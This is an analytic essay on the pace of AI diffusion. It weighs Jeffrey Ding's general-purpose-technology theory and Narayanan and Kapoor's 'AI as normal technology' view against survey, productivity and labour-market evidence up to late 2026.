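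Ding uses Japan to test what happens when a country dominates leading sectors without spreading the technology widely. Japan did not become the leading economic power, although many people predicted it would in the 1980s, when its firms excelled in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese productivity kept pace with that of the United States in industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in industries that used it intensively. American universities had made computer science a separate discipline and trained large numbers of software engineers, while Japanese universities were very slow to adapt.

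David Kang, another of the *Asia Policy* reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that he is interested in economic size and efficiency combined, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These figures must use different prices, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person would give it only about 43% of American total output. The 71% probably reflects the very strong yen of those years. Japan came close to the United States in efficiency, as Ding argues, but Kang is right that it had little prospect of matching the American economy in size.

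Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform for its slow growth, which averaged 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding's comparison of industries is better evidence than the national totals, because a general slump would not by itself explain why producers of information technology kept up while industries that used it fell behind. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of slow diffusion from those of failed reform, since an industry with little competition may both resist reform and use computers poorly.

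The American side of the comparison gives Ding's theory mixed support. More than two-fifths of what computers added to US productivity growth in the late 1990s came from the industries that made them, which is the kind of narrow source the leading-sector theory predicts. The rest came from firms having more computers per worker, which fits his theory better.

### Choosing the technology after the result

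Critics question how Ding identifies general-purpose technologies. Daniel Drezner, who finds him persuasive about the past, objects that the theory is of little use for the future unless people can identify such a technology in advance. Identifying the technology is also a problem in the historical cases. Ding considered iron, the steam engine and the factory system for Britain, and several candidates besides machine tools for the United States. A historian who already knows which country won, and roughly when, is likely to find some widely used technology that spread there at the right time.

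Ding's attention to timing provides some protection, since it rules out famous candidates such as electricity. But iron and steam are also on his list of possible leading sectors, and Gao similarly finds that the two categories sometimes overlap in the book. The theories then differ over whether a country gained from iron by dominating the iron industry or by using iron machines in all its other industries. Establishing which happened takes detailed records, which are scarce for the 18th century.

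In reply to Drezner, Ding points to attempts to identify such technologies from patents. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of technology use the vocabulary of a given invention. Image analysis, a field closely tied to modern AI, came near the top of a ranking based on patents from 2005 to 2010, as did several older electrical technologies. Ding admits that if he had been writing in 2000, his chapter on the future might well have been about nanotechnology, which attracted similar hopes then and has since disappointed. His own cases give another reason for caution, because the technology that mattered most was often older and less exciting than the one that drew the most attention.

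### Separating diffusion from innovation

Adapting a technology to a new industry usually requires further invention, so diffusion and innovation overlap. American chemical engineers both spread existing processes and developed new ways to use them. In the 1990s the United States used computers more widely than Japan and also led in software and microprocessors. A leading-sector theorist could say that the United States won because Microsoft and Intel dominated the new leading sectors, an account Ding discusses as "Wintelism".

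Wei and Solingen suggest that countries with an early monopoly on a technology may also be more likely to spread it widely. They think the Japanese case helps to answer this concern, since Japan had an early lead without wide use. But Japan is only one case, and Ding's three cases together give him few chances to observe an early lead and wide use separately.

Other research uses larger samples. Ding cites William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo's comparison of American counties by their density of engineers and of patents in 1880. Counties with more of either were richer in 2000, but engineers made the bigger difference. Counties don't compete for world leadership, however, and engineers may have moved to places that were already promising. Michelle Alexopoulos found that in the postwar United States, new books about technology predicted later changes in productivity better than patents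 or research spending did. Both studies suggest that the spread of technical knowledge has effects that measures of invention miss.

Ding's book also includes a statistical analysis of software engineering skills and computer use in a wider set of countries. This is evidence on whether skills help a technology spread, but it can't show that wider use makes a country the leading power, because few countries have ever been one.

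Ding accepts that research spending and advanced training matter for technological leadership, but says that earlier writers misunderstood how. Research helps a country understand and adopt other people's inventions as well as make its own. He would therefore shift some money towards applied research that helps firms use new processes on a large scale, without abandoning basic science.

### How far the theory applies to AI

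Ding considers AI the most important general-purpose technology of the near future. He measures its spread from 2012, when a system called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and established the method known as deep learning. Earlier technologies took at least four decades to deliver their benefits, so the same lag would last until the 2050s. He predicts more firmly that the main productivity gains are unlikely before 2030, and he repeated this prediction in the ECIPE interview.

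Ding recognises that the lag may be shorter this time. In his thesis he cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expects AI to spread faster because algorithms travel digitally and more venture capital is available. Ding says that the lag "has shrunk a little bit", but notes that computers still took decades to affect productivity even though they needed less new infrastructure. He expects the need for access to computing power, training and changes in business processes to slow AI's spread too.

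A shorter lag would not overturn his theory as long as rivals could still catch up well before most of the gains arrived. The theory would be harder to defend if the leader could prevent imitation, or if AI removed the shortage of skilled people that his argument depends on. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it could replace workers and so drive its own diffusion.

Ding argues that globalisation makes national differences in diffusion more important. He draws on research showing that new technologies now reach other countries sooner but take longer to spread from the leading firms to the rest of each economy. If every country receives an invention at about the same time, how it spreads within each country matters more. He concedes that the contest between the United States and China may differ from earlier ones, because the American military lead is unusually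 large and economic strength may be harder to turn into advanced weapons than it was.

### The United States and China

Ding infers that the United States is better placed than China to gain from AI, and that people who compare the two by research papers, patents and research spending overestimate China. When he wrote his thesis, China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology. American firms spent 29% of their technology budgets on cloud computing in 2017, more than double the Chinese share. China installed 154,000 industrial robots in 2018, more than the United States and Japan combined, but ranked only 20th for robots per manufacturing worker, while the United States ranked eighth. These figures are old, and some analysts expected even then that China would eventually lead the world in robots per worker.

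His evidence on skills is more central to the theory. By his count, 159 American universities meet a low standard for training average AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. The United States also published more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers as China did.

Ding's university count may leave out many of the people who matter most to his argument. He contrasts the famous AI researcher Andrew Ng with Yuan Wenkai, a former clerk who went to an ordinary vocational school and automated part of a Chinese warehouse so that it could sort 20,000 more orders an hour. Ding thinks China's prospects depend more on people like Yuan. Gao reports that one Chinese vocational programme trained more than 4 million technicians in AI-related skills between 2019 and 2023. If the training was any good, Ding's theory gives more reason to worry about Chinese competition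 than his university count suggests.

Ding recommends that American policymakers give more support to the community colleges that train AI workers and focus less on preventing breakthroughs from leaking to China. Drezner doubts that politicians will plan for benefits that arrive decades later. Ding answers that they can at least avoid doing harm, for example by continuing to admit Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers.

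## The argument that AI will spread at the same pace

Ding bases his forecast for AI mainly on how long earlier technologies took to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar forecast by asking what has to happen before AI can change an economy. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

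Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription is that people should keep AI under their control. It matters for the forecast because part of the delay they predict is delay they want people to choose.

### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan argues in his slides that invention, product development, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limit. The last column of the table lists what we would expect to see if those limits are real.

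| Stage | What slows it | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some skills can only be learned in use | fastest progress where AI can practise without users |
| Product development | a model that can do a task may not do it reliably | useful products at different times in different fields |
| Adoption | people need time to learn, and risky uses need testing | high-stakes uses far behind low-stakes ones |
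| Diffusion | firms, laws and norms have to change | decades before large economic effects, even if models improve rapidly |

Developers have to turn a model's general ability into something useful one field at a time. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the score is weak evidence of whether the model could practise law. A company that sells AI to law firms still has to find out what stops lawyers from using it, and the answer may not help in selling AI to hospitals.

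Suppliers can help their customers through this stage. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. Like Detroit Edison's help to factories, this could shorten the delay, but the need for it supports the claim that developers have to adapt AI to each use.

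Testing and law slow AI further where mistakes can injure people. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the spread of AI in such fields lags decades behind innovation. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

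Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made much office work faster, and regulation is often the reason the rest is still slow. In law and science, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. They discuss this further with Justin Curl in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026). This argument is more about the size of the benefits than their timing, since waiting longer would not make the extra motions useful.

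### Why there may be no sudden jump

*AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) extends the argument to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The paper contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and soon changed world politics. If a company announced AGI, other firms would still have to build products, train staff and reorganise before much changed.

People might not even agree that the announcement was true. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". But an AI's ability to outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the AI could establish whether they would.

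The most valuable work also changes, because tasks lose value as AI makes them cheap and people move to other tasks. Suppose customers spend $50 on work that AI can do and $50 on work that it can't, and AI then cuts the price of the first kind by 90%. If they buy the same amounts as before, they now spend $5 and $50, so the work that AI can't do rises from 50% to 91% of their spending. If they buy ten times as much of the cheaper work, the shares stay the same.

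The arithmetic explains how human work could keep its value, but whether it will is an empirical question. People would fall behind if AI learned new tasks faster than they could train for them. In Narayanan's example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan does not think this is because of any identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Radiology is therefore good evidence against quick replacement, but not a clear case of people moving on to work that AI can't do.

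### How the predictions have fared

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. When the group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Near the end of 2026, that prediction looks right for the US economy as a whole, where productivity growth is close to its long-run average, but wrong for mathematics and programming.

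That split fits their account of invention, since AI can practise mathematics and programming without waiting for users. But it also fits the opposing view that these are only the first fields to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor have used software engineering as a test case, because AI is good at it and few regulations restrict its use there. In their 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, they argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of capability. They expect most other professions to be even more protected. Software is a fair test, since a fast transition should appear there early. But employers can also reduce their staff by not hiring, which doesn't show up in layoff figures, and the absence of mass layoffs so far is weak evidence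 that AI won't replace software engineers in the future.

Their view of AI agents has had to change more. In 2025 they were "extremely skeptical" that agents could be drop-in workers, and noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. A year later Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This weakens one of the obstacles their theory relies on, at least in software, though it does not refute the theory, which allows for rapid progress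 in capabilities.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions matter to how fast AI spreads, because an AI that planned and persuaded far better than people might get around many obstacles to its use. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute still ranked the best human forecasters above language models, but projected that the models would match them by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction about forecasting, but it would leave little room for the models to improve further without refuting it.

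### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. By September 2025 they thought the feeling had a real cause. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall, and had picked up some experience at work or from friends. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still think most people usually decide not to.

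In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), had accepted their account of the labour market but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons made AI unlike earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had always argued for their conclusions about the labour market and about misuse separately, and that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They hoped better defences would provide the protection that slow diffusion does not. AI could therefore have large effects on security long before it had large effects on productivity.

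The most important revision concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that their causal account would hold even if this happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

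Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted in May 2025 that they could be wrong about self-improvement, but Narayanan had now made the forecast depend on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then announced a research organisation, STABL, and listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which people need evidence. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than progress in capabilities does.

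### One prediction and one choice

In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), Steve Newman traces Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027* to where AI learns. *AI 2027* describes AI improving inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to improve mostly through use. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which after some twenty years of development still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow. Waymo has since begun driverless freeway rides, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had paused them nationwide for the second time that year.

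Newman concludes that the normal-technology view comes down to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when that is slower.

He suggests several ways the prediction could fail. AI might learn to program in the laboratory, and that skill might carry over to other work. AI might also adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. Even AI no cleverer than people could have large effects, because its owner could run a great many copies at high speed.

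Newman also imagines start-ups, or countries with little regulation, adopting AI early and outcompeting everyone else. But new firms took about twenty years to reach a large share of US employment in the computer age, so this competition would have to work much faster this time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to supervise AI because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, and they want regulation to strengthen this incentive. Their argument is convincing while errors are common and expensive. As AI becomes more reliable, the incentive weakens because supervision costs a firm more relative to the losses it prevents.

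### Whether the argument assumes that AI stays a tool

A more basic objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume their conclusion by treating AI as a tool. People have to redesign work around a tool, and they do so at human speed. But critics argue that AI that does skilled work might do some of the redesigning itself. The history of electricity can't settle whether it could, because people did all the redesigning of factories.

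Narayanan and Kapoor can answer part of this objection. They distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to do. Their argument can hold even if AI is capable of acting alone, as long as people refuse to let it. This avoids the circularity, but the forecast then depends on firms and governments showing restraint while they compete with one another. Some delays would remain even without restraint. For example, researchers testing a cancer drug would still have to wait to see how long patients live, even if an AI had designed the drug.

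The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. People who believe it can find it almost tautological that no jobs will remain, while others find it just as obvious that some will. That may be right about where the economy ends up, but people who agree completely about AI's eventual abilities could still disagree about how long the change will take.

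### Disagreement about capability and about diffusion

RAND's 2026 report treats the speed of diffusion as "a distinct dimension of disagreement", separate from how soon AI will reach a given capability. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who may expect AGI early or late but do not expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

According to the RAND team, people who expect rapid diffusion think that highly capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that slow their own deployment. Commercial and military competition would add to the pressure to adopt them. People who expect slow diffusion emphasise regulation, liability, the time it takes to build robots and factories, and opposition from workers and the public.

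Sarma and colleagues find the evidence mixed. People took up chatbots very quickly, but researchers in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. These results concern much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Even newer figures of this kind might not settle the question, because weak productivity could reflect either a failure to spread or the early part of a productivity J-curve. The RAND researchers think settling it may require observing far more capable systems, or a theory of how capable AI must be to overcome the obstacles.

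The two disagreements are partly linked, however. People who expect rapid diffusion think AI will be capable enough to remove the obstacles. Someone who expects only modest capabilities can't consistently share that view, while someone who expects very great ones could accept or reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore discount news of a model that only writes better answers, but not news of one that could take over the work of fitting AI into a firm.

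## How fast AI has spread so far

ChatGPT has been available for four years, long enough to compare AI's spread with that of earlier technologies. People have adopted AI quickly, but they use it for a small share of their work, and its effect on national productivity is still hard to detect.

### Access

AI could spread quickly because its users already had the equipment they needed. Electricity took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Computers took about twenty years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market machine went on sale. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

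In some countries, more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Appel and colleagues found that use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Claude is only one company's product, so AI use as a whole may be more even. But Comin and Mestieri found a similar gap in how intensively countries used older technologies.

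### How many workers use AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 to compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. In late 2024, nearly 40% of people in this age group used generative AI, and 23% of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer. Its overall use, at home and at work, had grown faster than that of either the personal computer or the internet.

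Esposito and Zhang count from an earlier date, when each technology's first usable product appeared. For AI they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. Seven years later, in the second quarter of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Only 25% used a computer at work seven years after the first personal computers of 1977. But 42% used the internet at work in 2001, six years after it opened to commerce, so by this measure AI has spread no faster than the internet.

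The table uses their dates to show how much the choice of starting point matters. It compares how long AI took to reach 45% of workers with how long computers took to reach 46%, a level they reached in 1993.

| Start of the clock | AI | Personal computer | AI's speed relative to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (AlexNet, 2012; microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 years | 22 years | 1.6 times |
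| First usable product (GPT-2, 2019; first personal computers, 1977) | 7 years | 16 years | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard (ChatGPT, 2022; IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 years | 12 years | 3.4 times |

AI has spread faster than the computer whichever starting point is used, but its lead ranges from modest to very large. Compared with the internet, AI has spread no faster if measured from GPT-2, but nearly twice as fast if measured from ChatGPT.

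GPT-2 seems a poor counterpart to the computers of 1977, because it was a research model that hardly anyone used for work, whereas anyone with enough money could buy and use an Apple II. Starting with ChatGPT is more reasonable, and it makes AI the fastest of the three. But ChatGPT's users already owned computers, so AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet had spread before it. The same applies to use at home. Counting from Esposito and Zhang's start date, AI reached around 40% of adults in five or six years, while electricity took 26 years to reach a similar share of households, which first had to be wired. These comparisons show that getting people to try AI is no longer a serious obstacle.

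Estimates of current AI use depend on the question asked. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Estimates of weekly use also differ. A study by Gallup and two other organisations found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*), while Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey found that 39% had used generative AI for work in the past week.

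### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% said yes. That share has grown by 7 or 8 percentage points in a year and is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%.

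The national figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The businesses that use AI therefore employ more than a quarter of American workers.

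Longer trends in the Census figures are easy to misread because the bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share of businesses that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% two years later. When the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, the share was immediately 17%. A chart that joined the two series would show a sudden jump in AI use that didn't happen. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was previously called AI. It's too early to know whether the new name has affected the answers.

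Inside organisations that have bought AI, use is growing much faster than the Census figures suggest. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage centrally. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text in which a language model writes. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, which accounted for about half of the total increase.

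Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If each firm's own reorganisation set the pace, use should depend mainly on how long the firm has had the product. The simultaneous rise suggests a common cause, perhaps a better model. If so, improvements in AI can increase its use before firms reorganise. However, a model that wrote longer answers to the same questions would also raise token counts at every firm at once.

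The same study has some evidence that complementary investment matters. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424. Adopters had also spent more per employee on organisation, research and software in the years before they bought ChatGPT Enterprise. This is consistent with AI benefiting firms most when they have already built the skills and systems to use it. But the link between adoption and organisational spending was no longer statistically significant once Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology firms and research-heavy industries.

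### How much of the work involves AI

Generative AI assisted 6.3% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses survey data from Bick, Blandin and Deming. The 2026 figure is nearly double the highest in Narayanan's slides, but still only one hour in sixteen. Among people who had used AI for work in the week surveyed, it assisted about one hour in six.

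Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They identified each worker's occupation, listed its ten most important tasks, and asked which of these the person did and which they did with AI. They repeated the survey four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people each time. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But for every task, no more than 70% of the people who did it used AI for it, and for most tasks fewer than 20% did.

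People who do almost the same work differ greatly in whether they use AI, and limits on what AI can do don't explain the difference. Clerical workers used AI less than researchers had predicted from the tasks in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance and limited technical skills may hold them back. Workers in occupations that allow more freedom to decide how to work tended to use AI more than predicted. Experienced users also applied it to more of their tasks. This may be because learning to use AI for one purpose makes it easier to use for others, in which case people would use it for more tasks over time even if the models stopped improving. But it may also be because enthusiasts start earlier and use AI for more things.

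Appel and colleagues found that businesses that connected their own software directly to Claude delegated tasks to it in 77% of their use, compared with about half of conversations in its chat window. They also found that complex tasks required a lot of background information, which is often scattered around a firm. Some firms may therefore need to do expensive work on their data before they can use AI for such tasks, which is a traditional kind of complementary investment.

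Most users have not reorganised their work in any obvious way. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort they made. This resembles the early use of electric motors to turn existing line shafts.

### From saved time to national productivity

Experiments have found much larger gains than national statistics. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this research and found gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller when researchers observed a workplace introducing AI rather than running an experiment. More than 70% of the experiments involved simple, well-defined tasks, so the results may not apply to a whole job.

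A gain of 15 to 30% in 6.3% of work hours would raise total output by only 0.9 to 1.9%. Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all their hours, slightly above this range. Such estimates can be badly wrong, since the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

AI's contribution to productivity growth depends on how quickly the share of work hours it saves increases. That share rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). If every hour saved had produced as much as an ordinary hour, AI would have added about half a percentage point to that year's productivity growth. That would be substantial, but productivity growth often varies by more than this from year to year for other reasons.

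Furman's estimate is lower. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since the end of 2019, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity rose by roughly 14% over the same period. If both this estimate and the workers' reports are about right, most of the time that AI saves has not yet become measured output. People may spend some of it resting or making improvements that statisticians don't record.

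Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen little benefit yet, which is the early part of a J-curve. Most have not used AI on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth use it well and have gained a lot. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no "AI miracle" in the data. He calculates that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from greater efficiency in the use of labour and capital together, and that this efficiency fell in 2026. His calculation predates the strong third quarter, which weakens his point about 2026 but not about the earlier years.

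Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. But they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects, and that most of the change is still to come.

### Growth from building data centres

The AI boom also raises output through spending on data centres, whose builders earn the same wages whether or not the computers inside turn out to be useful. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

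The effect on US output is much smaller than that figure suggests. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds to other countries' output. The accompanying rise in share prices has made American households richer and more willing to spend. With this included, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

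Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains from using AI. His estimate describes extra demand, which would largely reverse if construction stopped and share prices fell. Productivity gains from better ways of working would not disappear in the same way. Growth during the construction boom is therefore poor evidence of how far AI has spread through the economy, as a crash in AI shares would be.

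### Jobs

Some of the most precise evidence on jobs comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers who had taken up chatbots and for similar workers who had not. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they found no effect on either and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. Esposito and Zhang cite a longer follow-up that rules out effects larger than 2% two years after workers adopted the chatbots.

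Evidence from the United States is less reassuring for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could in principle do many of the tasks, relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI did tasks for people instead of helping them. The data company Revelio Labs repeated the comparison using workers' online profiles and found a gap of 20% for young workers and 7% for workers of all ages in August 2026. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, have found it as hard to get work as in a major recession.

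The Danish and American findings can both be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers and those in a few narrow occupations, though they describe the overall effect on the labour market as small and mixed.

Slow hiring is also the main finding of a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Few businesses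 used AI when the decline began in 2023, so AI can hardly have started it, although it may be prolonging it.

Layoff announcements are a worse guide. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. These counts probably depend heavily on how companies choose to explain their layoffs, since AI did not become less capable over the summer. Mihov thinks some companies use AI as an excuse for having hired too many people.

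In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. Slightly more reported an increase than a decrease (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). These figures count businesses rather than jobs, so a change at one large employer could affect more jobs than changes at many small ones.

Studies of whole industries have produced different results. Goldman Sachs found weaker job growth in industries that use AI more. Esposito and Zhang studied 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that employment at existing workplaces had fallen slightly further in industries more exposed to AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Both results could be right, because Goldman Sachs measured actual use of AI, while Esposito and Zhang measured how much of the work AI could do.

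### Two readings of the same figures

Both sides can find support in this evidence, though it counts against a sudden transformation having already begun. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the economy, AI becomes 50% more efficient and firms need time to expand their sales. If the whole improvement arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% almost immediately. If it arrives over seven years, roughly the pace of adoption so far, hours dip by only 0.2% and then recover. US payroll data show nothing like the sudden drop, but a 0.2% dip would be too small to show up in them, so the data are consistent with either a gradual transformation or no effect on employment at all.

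Trying AI has proved much easier than reorganising work around it, as the theory of slow diffusion predicts, but this doesn't show that the reorganisation will take decades. US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, when about half of workers used a computer, and AI has reached almost that share of workers within four years of ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence that the gains from AI are close, because AI still assists only a small part of most users' work.

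Simple extrapolation doesn't show how fast AI will spread either, because two years of survey data fit both linear and exponential growth. The share of work hours that AI assists will reach a quarter in about fifteen years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in five or six if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

The figures also trail the models, some of them by years.

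| Evidence | Most recent period covered |
|---|---|
| Danish surveys of chatbot use | late 2024 |
| Review of experiments | studies available by September 2025 |
| Use of ChatGPT Enterprise | March 2026 |
| US employment by industry and exposure to AI | first quarter of 2026 |
| Federal Reserve staff paper | mostly completed in June 2026 |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | second quarter of 2026 |

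Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, not agents that do long tasks on their own. Even in the ChatGPT Enterprise data, tools such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced only a small part of the output. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year the figure was often a day or more. The industry employment data that Esposito and Zhang used in November ended in March. With a similar delay, figures for the end of 2026 will not appear until the summer of 2027.

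## AI that replaces skilled workers instead of equipping them

In nearly all the surveys and experiments so far, workers use AI as a tool, and it helps only as much as they learn to use it. The forecast of slow diffusion makes sense in that case. It is less convincing if an employer can hand a whole job to AI, because then the workers who did that job don't have to learn to use it.

### Tools and substitutes

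A tool helps a worker produce more per hour, but the employer still needs the worker, whereas a substitute does the job without the worker. One test is whether the work continues after the worker leaves. A spreadsheet does not produce accounts without an accountant, but an automatic telephone exchange kept connecting calls after the operators had left.

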